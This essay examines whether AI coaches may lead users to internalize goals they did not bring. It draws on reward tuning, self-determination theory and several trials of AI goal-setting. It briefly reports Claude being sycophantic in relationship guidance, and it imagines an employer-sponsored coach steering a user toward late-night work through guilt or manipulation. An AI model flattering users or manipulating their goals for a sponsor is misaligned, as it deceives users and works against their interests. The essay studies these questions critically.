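# Whether an AI coach may try to make users internalize goals they did not originally hold

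## AI coaches and goals the user did not bring

An AI coach is a conversational AI system that works with a user over repeated sessions to change what the user does, such as how much she walks, when she goes to bed, or how she gives feedback to her staff. Newer coaches run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot can tell someone how many hours adults should sleep in a single exchange, whereas a coach asks about the user's goals, proposes a plan, checks a week later whether it has helped, and adjusts it.

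Many designers of AI coaches borrow from human health coaching. In *GPTCoach*, Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) describe health coaching as a partnership in which the coach helps a client choose healthy behaviours by setting goals, keeping the client accountable and giving education and feedback. They add that most programmes favour a non-prescriptive style, in which coach and client set the goals together. This is in slight tension with the programme's own aim of promoting healthy behaviour, which is set before any client arrives. If a client doesn't care about exercise, the coach can drop the subject or try to get her to care.

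The question is whether an AI coach may try to make users internalize *introduced goals*, which are goals they did not hold before the coach or its operator raised them. *Internalization* is the process by which a user comes to regulate her own pursuit of such a goal, without anyone reminding her.

### What the coaches do in late 2026

Google's Health Coach, which runs on the company's Gemini models, left its preview on 19 May 2026 and went on sale worldwide for $9.99 a month. More than 500,000 people gave feedback during the preview, according to *Google Health Coach is coming to New Zealand* (Charlston, 2026). The coach starts with a conversation in which the user can state her goals, routine, equipment and injuries, and Google promises that she can change the goals at any time by telling the coach. After that it draws on her sleep and fitness data, the weather, her location and, if she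 shares them, her medical records. By the company's description, the goals come from the user, but the coach also sends insights and nudges she has not asked for, which gives it some influence over what they discuss.

Employers usually pay for AI coaches at work and offer them as a benefit. Headspace, a mental-health company, says that more than 2,000 employers offer its AI companion, Ebb, and that sleep is among the problems people most often bring to it. Valence's *What 1 Million AI Coaching Conversations Reveal About the Real Challenges* (2026) covers a year of conversations with Nadia, a workplace coach that the company sells to employers. People mostly wanted help with performance reviews and with giving feedback. In conversations that showed signs someone might quit, burnout and overwork were the most common cause, at 31%. Valence is reporting on its own product, but its figures suggest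 that employees will talk about overwork to a coach their employer has bought. In October, EZRA (2026) announced a newer product, an AI partner named Cai, which is still in preview. Cai connects to Slack and Teams, nudges employees towards their coaching goals, and proposes a session with a human coach when it detects signs that someone needs one.

It is hard to say how many people have an AI coach, because the good surveys cover chatbot use in general. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% use chatbots, 20% use them for diet and fitness information, and 10% use them for emotional support or advice. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), based on a second Pew survey in June, reports that 34% use them for at least one of eight health reasons, which include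 working out the cause of a symptom and making sense of a lab result but not coaching.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of a million conversations with its model Claude. In about 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, and 27% of those conversations, or roughly one in sixty overall, were about health and wellness. People who return to the same coach every week are presumably a small part of any of these groups. Anthropic also notes that whether Claude changed anyone's mind cannot be determined from transcripts.

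### How reward tunes a language model

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one from those probabilities. Developers can change the probabilities by tuning the model with rewards. The model produces several replies *y* to a prompt *x*, and a human rater, a second model that predicts human ratings, or another AI system applying written standards gives each reply a score, called the reward, *r(x, y)*. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, *θ*, so that replies with above-average scores become more probable and the others less probable. Over many rounds this raises the expected reward, *J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]*, averaged over the prompts and the model's own replies. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, so that it still produces sensible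 prose. Any feature of the replies that raises the score becomes more common, even if the developer never specified it or had it in mind. The statement that a coach "tries" to instil a goal can be read as shorthand for saying that the reward, or the operator's instructions, push its replies towards that result.

Anthropic reports that Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed or praised too much, in 25% of conversations about relationships, a kind of guidance close to coaching. To train the next version, Opus 4.7, the company wrote artificial relationship scenarios, had the model produce two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well the responses followed Anthropic's written constitution for the model. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as its predecessor, but Anthropic notes that much else changed between the versions, so it cannot credit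 the fall to this training alone.

A developer can also score a coach without using the score as reward. In *How we are building the personal health coach*, Patel and Thng (2025) report over a million human annotations of Google's coach, covering safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization, and say that automated raters extend this work. They present the scores as validation and do not say that they serve as reward. None of the five criteria directly addresses where a goal came from, though personalization might partly cover it.

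### Means, ends and Maya

Take Maya, an office worker whose employer provides an AI coach. She signs up because she wants to sleep better. Ask her why, and she may say that she is tired of snapping at her children in the morning. Her goals form a chain, and philosophers divide the links into two kinds. A *final* goal is one that a person wants for its own sake. An *instrumental* goal is one that she wants because it leads to something else. To tell which she has, imagine that the link breaks. If Maya runs in order to sleep, and then learns that running does nothing for her sleep, a purely instrumental goal of running disappears. A final one survives the news. (Many goals are a bit of both, and then she would merely care less.)

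The coach can simply help with the goal Maya states. She says she wants to be in bed by eleven, and it reminds her at half past ten.

The coach can also show Maya how to get what she wants. Patel and Thng use the question "Do I get better sleep after exercising?" to explain how Google's coach works. It finds the relevant days in the user's own data, contrasts them, and compares the result with her usual pattern. If Maya's answer is yes, the coach has changed her beliefs and given her a reason to run, but that reason rests entirely on something she already wanted.

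Or the coach can bring Maya to hold a new goal that does not depend on her sleep. This is the hard case because it changes what she wants.

In practice, one can gradually become another. Maya might take up running for her sleep and find a year later that she runs because she loves it, without anyone having planned that. It looks different if the coach spent the year telling her that she was a runner now. A model can also introduce goals without anyone deciding that it should. While building Beebo, an exercise coach in an app named Bloom, a Stanford team that included Jörke first had an ordinary language model interview new users about their aims. Stanford HAI's *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset* (2026) reports that the model gave unsolicited advice and, in Jörke's words, "made assumptions about who you are and what you want". The team then put a chain of prompts around the model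 rather than retraining it. In this chain, one AI agent picks a conversational strategy from a list of eleven, such as asking an open question or reflecting what the user just said, and a second agent writes the reply.

Two versions of Maya's story make the question sharper:

- **Case A.** Over some weeks the coach brings Maya to value daily running. She would keep it up even if it did nothing for her sleep.
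- **Case B.** Over the same weeks the coach brings Maya to value answering work messages at night. She would keep it up even if her job did not depend on it.

In both cases, if you ask her about the new goal when she has time to think, she sincerely says that it is hers and that she is glad to have it.

Case B is hypothetical, and neither Headspace nor Valence nor EZRA describes a coach that does this. But it is ordinary for an employer to pay for an assistant and for an employee to discuss both her sleep and her workload with it.

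Most people will probably feel that A is fine and B is sinister, but the cases differ in several ways. Running may well improve Maya's sleep, which is what she came for help with, while answering messages at midnight will probably mean she sleeps less. Running also mainly benefits Maya, whereas late replies benefit her employer, the *sponsor*, meaning a third party that pays for the coach and wants something from the user. Neither description includes how the coach influenced her, whether by giving reasons, flattering her, or making her feel guilty. The feeling that B is worse could rest on any of these.

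### Did it work, did it help, was it acceptable?

It helps to ask three things about each case separately.

One is whether the coaching was *effective*. If the aim was for Maya to hold the new goal, it worked in both cases, by stipulation. Whether she actually runs is a further matter, and real trials show how far the two can separate. The Stanford team gave 54 people the Bloom app for four weeks, roughly half of them with Beebo and the rest with every language-model feature removed. Physical activity rose by about the same amount in both groups. What moved was the outlook of the people who had Beebo: they reported more satisfaction with their activity and a stronger belief that it was sufficient and good for them. So did Beebo work? As a way of getting people to exercise more than a good app already does, apparently not, at least in a month. As a way of changing how people think about exercise,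 it seems to have done something, though the evidence is a small group's answers to surveys. (Older chatbots did somewhat better on behaviour: Jörke and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a small-to-moderate effect on physical activity.)

Another question is whether the change was *beneficial*, that is, whether Maya's life goes better for it, which depends on what happens afterwards. Running probably does her good, unless she has a bad knee or the run takes up the one hour she had with her children. Answering messages at night probably does her harm, but it might also spare her an hour of dread every morning. The Bloom result raises the same question. Believing that you are active enough is good for you if you are, and some users had learned that gardening counts as exercise. For a person who does too little, the same belief could be comforting but mistaken.

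Another question is whether the change was *legitimate*, meaning acceptable in the way it came about. Later benefits do little to answer this. Suppose that in case A the coach told Maya every morning that people who skip a run let their families down, until she could not sit still without guilt, and that she came to love running only later. Suppose that in case B the coach told her openly that her employer would like faster replies in the evening, explained how this would affect her sleep, made clear that she could ignore the idea, and did not bring it up again, and Maya found that she liked going to bed with an empty inbox. The running is still better for her than the evening replies, but she came to it in a worse way. Some people will object to case B even so, because they think an employer has no business using a sleep coach for this. That objection is also about legitimacy, so data on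 how well Maya sleeps would not answer it.

Two bodies of work bear on that last question, and they seem at first to conflict. The first, self-determination theory, is Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's account of human motivation. Part of it describes how people take in goals from outside, as when a child comes to value honesty or a patient comes to value looking after her heart. Psychologists in this tradition regard the process as healthy, and they think it has gone well when the person pursues the goal because she finds it important, not out of guilt or pressure. By that standard, Maya's answer on Sunday is a good sign.

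Philosophers who write about manipulation would give much less weight to Maya being glad of her new goal. They disagree over the exact definition, but roughly they mean influence that works other than by engaging a person's capacity to judge reasons. Such influence can end in sincere endorsement, and if Maya resented the goal, one might say that the manipulation had only partly succeeded. Her gladness is therefore weak evidence that the coach treated her properly, and in case B it may even be part of what is disturbing.

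The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Deci and Ryan care about the conditions under which people internalize a goal as well as the result, and hardly any philosophers think a goal is tainted merely because someone else suggested it. Much depends on whether manipulation can produce the fullest acceptance that self-determination theory describes, or only something that closely resembles it. That is partly an empirical question about how people come to hold their goals.

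## How people come to hold a goal set by someone else

Deci and Ryan, in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (2000), base their account of motivation on three psychological needs. *Competence* is the need to be effective at what one does, *relatedness* is the need for secure connections with other people, and *autonomy* is the need to act from one's own will rather than under pressure. They call these needs rather than wants because they think a person deprived of any one of them will fare badly, even if she says she doesn't care about it, just as a plant withers without water whatever else it gets. Power and possessions are not needs in this sense, since plenty of people do well with little of either.

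Autonomy in this sense has little to do with independence. If a doctor prescribes Maya a pill and she takes it because she sees the point of it, she acts autonomously. (Philosophers use the word in other ways, some of them more demanding.)

### From a discount to a way of life

Suppose Maya has never thought about running until the coach brings it up. Deci and Ryan distinguish four ways she might then be motivated to run. They call these types of *regulation* and place them on a continuum from most controlled to most autonomous.

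*External regulation* is at the controlled end of the continuum. Maya says, "I get money off my insurance if I log three runs a week." She hasn't internalized the goal, and Deci and Ryan would expect her to stop running soon after the discount ends.

The next type is *introjection*, as in "I'd feel like a slob if I skipped today." Nobody is paying Maya any more, but she now rewards herself with pride and punishes herself with guilt and shame. She has taken in the rule without accepting it, so it still feels like a demand. Introjected goals tend to outlast external ones, though Deci and Ryan regard them as unstable.

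With *identification*, Maya accepts the value of running. She would say, "Running is important to me because I want to stay healthy." She would run even if nobody, herself included, would scold her for staying in.

*Integration* is the fullest form. *Motivation and Education* (Deci, Vallerand and colleagues, 1991) gives the example of a teenager who feels torn between being a good student and being a good athlete. The teenager identifies with both goals, but has integrated them only when they fit with each other and with everything else he or she cares about. If Maya had integrated her goal, she might say, "I run because I want to be well and have some patience left for the kids, so I go at lunchtime and leave the evenings alone."

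Introjection and identification can be hard to tell apart from the outside. In Ryan and Connell's 1989 study of schoolchildren, which Deci and Ryan describe, children with either kind of reason tended to try hard, and their parents rated them as motivated. But those with introjected reasons were more anxious and coped worse with failure, while those who identified with schoolwork enjoyed it more. A coach that sees only Maya's step count cannot tell which kind of reason she has for running.

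Deci, Vallerand and colleagues argue that older children and adults can integrate a new goal directly, and sometimes quickly, without first being motivated by guilt, which comes earlier on the continuum. So a coach can't defend guilt-tripping users as a necessary stage.

*Intrinsic motivation* is doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, so even integrated running doesn't qualify. The integrated Maya runs for the sake of other things she values, which makes her goal still instrumental, whereas a Maya who loved the rhythm of running would run even if it did her no good. Deci and Ryan say that fully internalized motivation doesn't typically become intrinsic. In Case A, Maya would keep running even if it did nothing for her sleep, which is consistent with either integrated or intrinsic motivation.

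The difference matters in practice because reasons can persuade Maya that running is worthwhile, but it is hard to argue her into enjoying it. Some common features of fitness apps may even make her enjoy it less. Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 studies and found that tangible rewards for doing a task reduced people's intrinsic motivation to do it. Other experiments found the same effect from threats, deadlines and surveillance. Deci and Ryan acknowledge that the reward finding remains controversial, and Eisenberger and Cameron had earlier pooled the evidence and called the effect largely a myth. These experiments mostly concern activities that people already found interesting, so they are more relevant to whether an app could spoil Maya's existing enjoyment than to whether it could give her a new goal.

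### Whose goal it was to begin with

All of this can happen with a goal that didn't start with Maya. Internalization means taking in rules and values from outside, and Deci and Ryan think people have a natural tendency to take in those of the groups they live in. As children grow older, they increasingly do on their own what adults once had to make them do.

In *Self-Determination Theory*, Ryan and Deci (2017) define the self mainly by whether a person acts with a sense of volition and endorses what she is doing, and much less by how she describes or rates herself. On this view, a goal that a coach suggested last month can be as much a person's own as one she has had since she was ten. This seems right about the goals people take on from others as they grow up, since otherwise hardly anyone would have goals of their own. But it also means that who chose the goal, and why, matters only if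 it affects how the person holds it.

Deci and Ryan think the manner of the influence affects how fully a person internalizes a goal. Support for competence and relatedness is enough for her to internalize it partly, either by introjecting it or by identifying with it while keeping it separate from the rest of her life. Integration also takes *autonomy support*, which is influence that gives reasons, acknowledges her feelings and avoids pressure. She needs room to think the goal over, accept it freely and change it where it doesn't suit her. Suppose a friendly coach praises Maya's progress and remembers her children's names, but keeps pressing her when she says no. If Deci and Ryan are right, the coach will probably get her running, but her motive will be closer to guilt than conviction.

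### A dull task and three ways of asking

In *Facilitating Internalization*, Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994) studied internalization in a laboratory, using a deliberately uninteresting task. They varied whether they gave participants a meaningful reason for doing the task, whether they acknowledged that it was boring, and whether they spoke in terms of choice or control. After working on the task, participants had a free period in which they could continue it or do something else. The researchers took how much participants continued as a sign of internalization, since nobody was now asking them to. Participants then completed a questionnaire about their experience, including how much they valued and enjoyed the task and how free they had felt.

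Each of the three factors increased how much people carried on with the task and how much they said they valued and enjoyed it.

Some people carried on even when the experimenters had offered little or no support. To find out whether they had internalized the task in the same way as people given more support, the researchers looked at correlations within the groups. Among participants who had received two or three of the factors, those who did more of the task in the free period also tended to value it more, enjoy it more and feel freer. Among those who had received one or none, the correlations were negative, so people who did more tended to feel less free and enjoy it less. The researchers read the first pattern as integration and the second as introjection. Persistence should rise with acceptance if people carry on because they have accepted a task, so when the most persistent people are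 the least happy about it, something other than acceptance is presumably keeping them at it.

This is ingenious, but feeling free and seeing the point of a task amount to less than the word "integration" suggests. Deci and Vallerand's definition requires a fit with the rest of a person's values, needs and identities, and none of the three self-reports measures that. The well-supported participants' state looks more like identification. The introjection reading is also a guess about the cause. Guilt might keep a person at a task she dislikes, but so might the suspicion that the experimenter is still watching, which would make it external regulation. And a correlation describes a group, so it can't show whether or how any one participant had internalized the task.

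The result is also uncomfortable, because the experimenters chose a dull activity and got people to value it more by giving a reason, showing some sympathy and wording things carefully. For this to work psychologically, the reason has to make sense to the participant, but it doesn't have to be true. An employer who wanted Maya to answer messages at midnight could use the same method.

### Two brochures and a pandemic

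Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht (2011), in *Ironic Effects of Antiprejudice Messages*, applied the same ideas to a moral value. They randomly assigned 103 non-Black students in Toronto to three groups. The first read a brochure that stressed choice and explained why reducing prejudice is worthwhile. The second read a brochure that urged them to combat prejudice and comply with social norms. The third read only a short introduction that defined prejudice. Immediately afterwards, the first group showed less prejudice against Black people than the third on a standard questionnaire, and the second showed more.

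A second experiment, with 109 students, used subtler prompts. Some students considered statements saying, for example, that they enjoy relating to people from other groups, and wrote about why being unprejudiced is satisfying. Others considered statements about guilt and disapproval and wrote about obligation. The same pattern appeared on both the questionnaire and a reaction-time test of how strongly people associate each race with good and bad things.

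The evidence that pressure makes people hold a value less is shaky. This matters because, if pressure does have that effect, coaches that use guilt defeat their own purpose, and much of the worry about them goes away. The groups had about 35 people each, and the first experiment's finding that a controlling brochure increased prejudice only just reached statistical significance. The brochure also didn't lower motivation as expected. On an index of self-determined motivation, its readers averaged -2.54 and the students without a brochure averaged -2.57, so a loss of motivation can't explain why the readers expressed more prejudice. Legault and colleagues suggest that these students were being defiant. Oddly, the comparison group in the second experiment, at the same university, averaged 3.33 on the same index. The gap between the two comparison groups is larger than any difference that a brochure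 or prompt produced.

The Psychological Science Accelerator, an international network of laboratories, ran a far bigger test during the pandemic, between April and September 2020. It showed people a message about social distancing that gave reasons and emphasized choice, a forceful message that relied on shame, or no message at all. *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) reports the results from 25,718 people in 89 countries. Because almost any difference is statistically significant in a sample this large, the researchers committed in advance to counting an effect only if its entire 95% confidence interval lay more than 0.05 standard deviations from zero.

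| Average score | Controlling message | No message | Autonomy-supportive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of being pressured | 4.15 | 3.76 | 3.46 |
| Autonomous motivation | 6.01 | 5.96 | 6.09 |
| Controlled motivation | 4.68 | 4.34 | 4.58 |
| Defiance | 2.79 | 2.79 | 2.54 |
| Intention to distance next week | 5.54 | 5.60 | 5.56 |

The top row suggests that people noticed the tone, but the tone made almost no difference to whether they internalized the goal. Autonomous motivation, which here means distancing because one sees its value, was 0.08 points higher after the supportive message than after the controlling one, a difference that fell short of the researchers' threshold. Legault and colleagues reported that their brochures accounted for 14% of the variation in students' motivation (their test statistic implies closer to 11%). The roughly corresponding figure here is 0.1%. The messages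 also didn't change what people intended to do over the next week or the next six months, a result that *The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset* describes as unexpected.

Two predictions did better. The controlling message raised controlled motivation, which comes from guilt and fear of disapproval, compared with no message. The supportive message lowered defiance by a quarter of a point, or about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with the controlling one. But people who read the controlling message were no more defiant than people who read nothing, so there was no sign of the backfire from Toronto. The supportive message also seems to put some pressure on people, which is awkward for anyone designing a gentle coach. People who read it averaged 4.58 on controlled motivation, much closer to the controlling group than to the group that saw no message.

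This evidence weakens the theory considerably as a claim about the wording of a single message. A coach that sends "you might like to" instead of "you must" will probably annoy people slightly less, but there is little reason here to expect much more. The theory is less damaged as a claim about coaching over weeks, because nobody in the experiment was meeting a new goal for the first time. The participants already endorsed distancing strongly and most were already doing it, so they had little left to internalize. They had also been hearing about it for months, from all sides and in every tone, so even the group that received no message had already been exposed to similar ones.

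Another result from the same data is more favorable to the theory. People with more autonomous motivation intended to distance more, with a correlation of about 0.43 for the next week and 0.47 for the next six months after the researchers adjusted for controlled motivation. But both measures came from the same questionnaire, and people who intend to follow a rule anyway may readily say they believe in it.

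### Months with the same doctor

The evidence closest to coaching comes from longer relationships. Deci and Ryan review a six-month diet programme for severely obese patients. Those who found the staff more supportive of their autonomy gave more autonomous reasons for taking part, lost more weight, and had kept more of it off at 23 months. Diabetes patients who found their providers more supportive in this way controlled their blood sugar better over a year. In a study of smokers, trained observers rated how much the doctors supported autonomy, so contented patients could not inflate the ratings. Higher ratings predicted more autonomous motivation, which in turn predicted whether chemical tests confirmed that patients had quit at six and thirty months.

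In a study of a goal introduced by others, Williams and Deci followed medical students through a course that taught them to attend to patients' psychological and social circumstances as well as their biology. Students whose instructors were more supportive of their autonomy internalized this value more, and their behaviour still reflected it six months after the course ended.

These are associations, though, and the causation could run the other way. Deci, Vallerand and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pelletier and Vallerand told randomly chosen teachers that their students were intrinsically motivated and told the other teachers the opposite. The teachers who expected unmotivated students became much more controlling. A smoker who arrives determined to quit may likewise make her doctor more supportive. But there is also some evidence that autonomy support affects motivation. deCharms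 taught a group of teachers to support autonomy, and their students then showed more intrinsic motivation and achieved more than the students of untrained teachers. Autonomy support that goes on for months plausibly helps people internalize goals, but it is much less clear how large the effect is for an adult who didn't want the goal in the first place.

### Could Maya integrate the late-night messages?

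The theory also seems to imply a limit on what people can integrate. An integrated goal has to fit a person's needs as well as her values, and Deci and Ryan hold that the three basic needs are innate, so she can't change them to fit the goal. She might therefore introject a goal that frustrates those needs, or even identify with it, but she could never fully integrate it. Deci and Ryan say something close to this about the ways people adapt when their needs go unmet, such as rigidly controlling what they eat. They expect such adaptations to damage vitality and health even if the person claims to value them.

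This would be good news about case B, the late-night messages. Even if Maya sincerely said the goal was hers, a psychologist could still have reason to doubt that she had made it fully her own. Human nature would offer some protection against the worst introduced goals.

Deci, Vallerand and colleagues define integration partly as harmony with a person's needs. The limit is therefore true by definition, since a goal that frustrates her needs counts as unintegrated and no experiment could show otherwise. Deci and Ryan also identify needs by the harm that follows from thwarting them, so the claim that frustrating a need is bad for people is partly true by definition as well.

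The theory could still be wrong that these are the needs all humans have, or that people who embrace a need-frustrating goal will show signs of strain despite their enthusiasm. The first claim matters a good deal to Ryan and Deci, who present the theory as empirical and reject the relativist view that what people need from their surroundings depends only on their culture. The limit itself is for now mostly a definition with a plausible prediction attached. To test it, researchers would have to measure integration without asking about needs, measure need frustration separately, and then look for people who score high on both. The experiments with the dull task, the brochures and the pandemic messages didn't attempt this. Two of the main questionnaires for students leave out integration, in one case because the researchers assumed that schoolchildren were too young for it.

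Even if the prediction is correct, it doesn't rule out case B, because it isn't obvious that late-night messages frustrate any of the three needs. Sleep is a bodily need, not one of the three. Maya may feel more competent with an empty inbox, and her colleagues may be warmer towards her, though her mornings with her children may be worse. The limit applies if she can't leave the phone alone even when she wants to, because her autonomy suffers. But if she likes the habit and could drop it any evening, it is hard to say which need it frustrates. Running could fail the same test if it left her too little time for her family.

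Maya's other values look like a better obstacle. The late messages conflict with being patient with her children in the morning, as long as she cares about that. But she can resolve the conflict by giving up the messages or by coming to care less about the mornings. Either change would make her goals fit together again, and that alone doesn't settle which one she should make. A coach that worked on Maya for a year could help her integrate the late messages by weakening the values that conflict with them. Only her needs are supposed to be fixed, and very different lives can satisfy those.

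Deci and Ryan's requirements for the process are more useful for judging case B. For Maya to integrate the goal, she must have had a real opportunity to examine it and change it. In practice, that has to include the chance to reject it, and an employer that wants its messages answered has a reason not to make that easy. A coach can also pass on this kind of pressure, at least when the coach is a person. In another experiment that Deci, Vallerand and colleagues describe, researchers reminded half of a group of teachers that they were responsible for getting students to perform to high standards. Those teachers became much more controlling than the rest.

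## Whether goals written or proposed by an AI become the user's own

Almost all the evidence on internalization comes from people influencing other people, as teachers, doctors or experimenters. Several teams have now run trials in which an AI system writes a goal for someone or helps them pursue one. These trials measured things that are close to internalization and easy to mistake for it, but hardly any measured internalization itself.

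*Psychological ownership* is the feeling that a goal is one's own. Researchers ask about it directly, with statements like "I feel like these are my goals." The usual theory is that the feeling grows as a person controls something, puts effort into it and gets to know it well. This would explain why people overvalue furniture they assembled themselves.

*Self-concordance* is the degree to which a goal expresses a person's lasting interests and values. In a measure that goes back to the psychologists Kennon Sheldon and Tim Kasser, she rates from 1 to 5 how far she pursues the goal for each of four reasons, and the researcher combines the ratings:

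self-concordance = (intrinsic + identified) − (introjected + external)

The score runs from −8 to +8. Suppose Maya is fully convinced that running is worthwhile but doesn't enjoy it, and feels no guilt or pressure. She scores (1 + 5) − (1 + 1) = 4, half the maximum, because the formula also counts enjoyment, which Deci and Ryan don't expect internalization to produce. If she runs equally out of conviction and guilt, she scores 0, and so does someone who has no particular reason to run.

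Both measures describe a goal at one moment, whereas internalization happens over time. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Optimized but Unowned* that a goal can score high on one measure and low on the other. If Maya writes "answer every message within the hour" because she is afraid of her manager, she may feel that the goal is hers even though it has little to do with what she values. A chatbot's suggestion that she "be more patient with the children in the mornings" may fit her values and still feel like someone else's idea.

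### Three goals, retyped

Chi and colleagues ran the most direct test of what happens when an AI writes the goals. In early 2026 they recruited 470 American adults who hadn't yet made New Year's resolutions and asked them to write at least 100 words about the past year. They asked about things like the year's most significant moments and didn't bring up goals. They then randomly assigned some participants to read a short explanation of the SMART checklist (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant, time-bound) and write three goals of their own. For the others, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted three goals from the reflection, and participants had to retype them word for word. Two weeks later, 332 participants came back.

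| | Wrote their own goals | Retyped the AI's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality on the SMART checklist (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Felt authorship (0–100) | 94.9 | 35.8 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Goals reflect what I truly want (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Feel capable of achieving them (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Ownership two weeks later (1–7) | 5.84 | 4.23 |
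| Had acted on two or more goals | 72.8% | 46.6% |

Another language model scored the AI's goals as much better, and human raters who looked at 90 of the goals agreed. But the AI's goals made people less confident of success, though Chi and colleagues had expected better-formed goals to make them at least as confident. People also remembered the AI's goals less well, even though those goals contained more numbers and deadlines.

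Participants' sense of ownership over the AI's goals stayed the same over the two weeks. It should have risen if they had gradually been making the goals their own, so Chi and colleagues conclude that internalization mostly didn't happen in that time. This seems right, though they never asked participants whether they were acting from guilt, pressure or conviction. Average ownership was 4.2 out of 7, just above the midpoint, so participants as a group didn't reject the AI's goals. Their answers also varied far more than those of people who had written their own goals (a standard deviation of 1.90 against 0.86), so some participants probably took to the AI's goals quite readily.

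Chi and colleagues also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the damage ownership explained. This method measures how much of the gap between two groups disappears after adjusting for a third variable. Ownership accounted for 84% to 108% of the gaps in motivation. (A figure above 100% means that the adjustment slightly reversed the gap.) The SMART score accounted for none of the gap in commitment, confidence or importance. Ownership accounted for 32% of the gap in action, but that estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero.

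The 84% to 108% is less impressive than it sounds, because participants answered all these questions in one sitting and some of the questions are nearly the same. Someone who denies that a goal is hers will hardly say that it reflects what she truly wants. The link between ownership and action is more interesting, and Chi and colleagues argue that its direction is unambiguous because they measured ownership before anyone had a chance to act. That rules out people feeling that the goals were theirs because they had acted on them, but something else could have affected both ownership and action. The obvious candidate is that the AI picked the wrong goals, since it had to guess what a person wanted from next year from a short text about last year. A participant who said that the result didn't reflect what she wanted may have been right. The experiment changed both who chose the goals and who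 worded them, so it can't show which mattered. A version in which people choose the goal and the AI only words it would help separate the two.

The loss was larger among people low in self-efficacy, or general confidence in their ability to get things done. The drop in commitment explained by lower ownership was 1.57 points for people one standard deviation below the average in self-efficacy and 1.01 points for people one standard deviation above it. Chi and colleagues find this troubling because they think unconfident people are the most likely to ask an AI for help. That is plausible, but they inferred it from earlier research and didn't test it.

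This experiment is a rather weak test of introduced goals. The goals came from the participants' own reflections, so some people may have been retyping a tidier version of something they already wanted. Nobody coached them towards the goals either, and the AI gave no reasons, answered no questions and allowed no changes. The figures for action come from participants' own reports that they had taken at least one concrete step.

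### When people choose the goal themselves

Better-formed goals may fail to motivate people even when they wrote the goals themselves. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026), 543 British adults each chose a goal, such as running a marathon or learning Python, and worked on it with one of five chatbots. The plainest chatbot explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then waited for an answer. The most elaborate offered examples tailored to the user and kept asking questions until the goal had details such as a date and a measurable result. Specificity, scored from 0 to 4, averaged 2.15 with the plainest chatbot and 3.62 with the most elaborate, and the plans improved even more. But commitment averaged 4.22 out of 5 with the plainest chatbot and 3.96 with the most elaborate, and people's intention to act was also a little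 lower with the most elaborate. Perhaps a precise plan shows people how demanding their goal is.

A coach can also help people make progress on their goals without changing their reasons for pursuing them. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, a preprint, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked 517 employed adults to set three career goals for the coming month. Some first talked for about 20 minutes with Leon, an AI career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Others answered a written questionnaire on similar topics, and the rest had no help. Two weeks later, the researchers had usable data from 323 people. On a seven-point scale, the Leon group reported more progress than the group without help (3.45 against 3.02), but not significantly more than the questionnaire group (3.34).

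Self-concordance was about the same in all three groups. Leon instead raised felt accountability, the sense that the system would hold the user to her goal. This may be useful, but doing something because somebody will check is near the controlled end of Deci and Ryan's continuum. A user could make good progress for two weeks because she expects Leon to ask about it, yet care no more about the goal than she did at the start. Schimpf and colleagues also note that everyone in the trial had chosen their own goals, which left little room for self-concordance to improve.

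Leon's instructions were to put users' own priorities first and not to force goals on them. As a result, 40% of the goals people set with this career coach had nothing to do with their careers, compared with 13% in the group without help and 11% in the questionnaire group. This is modest evidence that an operator can build a coach that follows users' priorities even when they fall outside the operator's subject, though the operator decides whether to do so.

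An AI coach may even weaken a person's commitment to a goal. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers, either in conversation with an AI agent or by answering fixed questions alone. The people who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. Whether this was a bad outcome depends on the plans, since a good listener might well leave someone less sure about a career that doesn't suit her.

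The best sign of a change in attitude comes from *Bloom* (Jörke, Genc and colleagues, 2026), a four-week trial of an exercise app. The trial found no gain in activity from adding an AI coach, but people with the coach enjoyed exercise more and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. They also spent more than five times as long in the app as people without the coach. Jörke and colleagues suggest that the change in outlook comes first and lasting changes in behaviour follow. They may be right, but the study was too short and small to show it. People who volunteer to try an exercise app presumably value exercise already, so the coach was probably strengthening a goal they already had.

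### Walking with Alex

*When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Rapp and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an introduced goal, because the researchers set the goal themselves. They gave 280 students in Lausanne a target of 10,000 steps a day and randomly assigned them to walk alone, with a human partner, or with one of two versions of an AI partner called Alex. Alex sent encouraging messages and reported fictional step counts as its own, which a language model had chosen to be suitably challenging. After three months the researchers withdrew the partners and kept counting steps for another three. This design suits the question well, because a person who has internalized a goal should keep to it without a partner.

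The students with Alex did not walk significantly more than the students on their own, either during the first three months or afterwards. Relative to their own starting levels, they did slightly worse. Yet they rated their bond with Alex at around 4 to 4.5 out of 7, while students paired with a human rated theirs at about 2.6. This fits Deci and Ryan's view that a warm relationship can support only partial internalization if the person has no say in the goal. One student explained what was wrong with the target: "I need to reach a place that is beautiful for me."

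Only 128 students in the trial supplied step data for the full six months, so it could have missed a small effect. The researchers had also selected students who were already fairly active and ready to do more, so although the number of steps was new to them, the general aim probably wasn't. The researchers didn't measure why the students walked.

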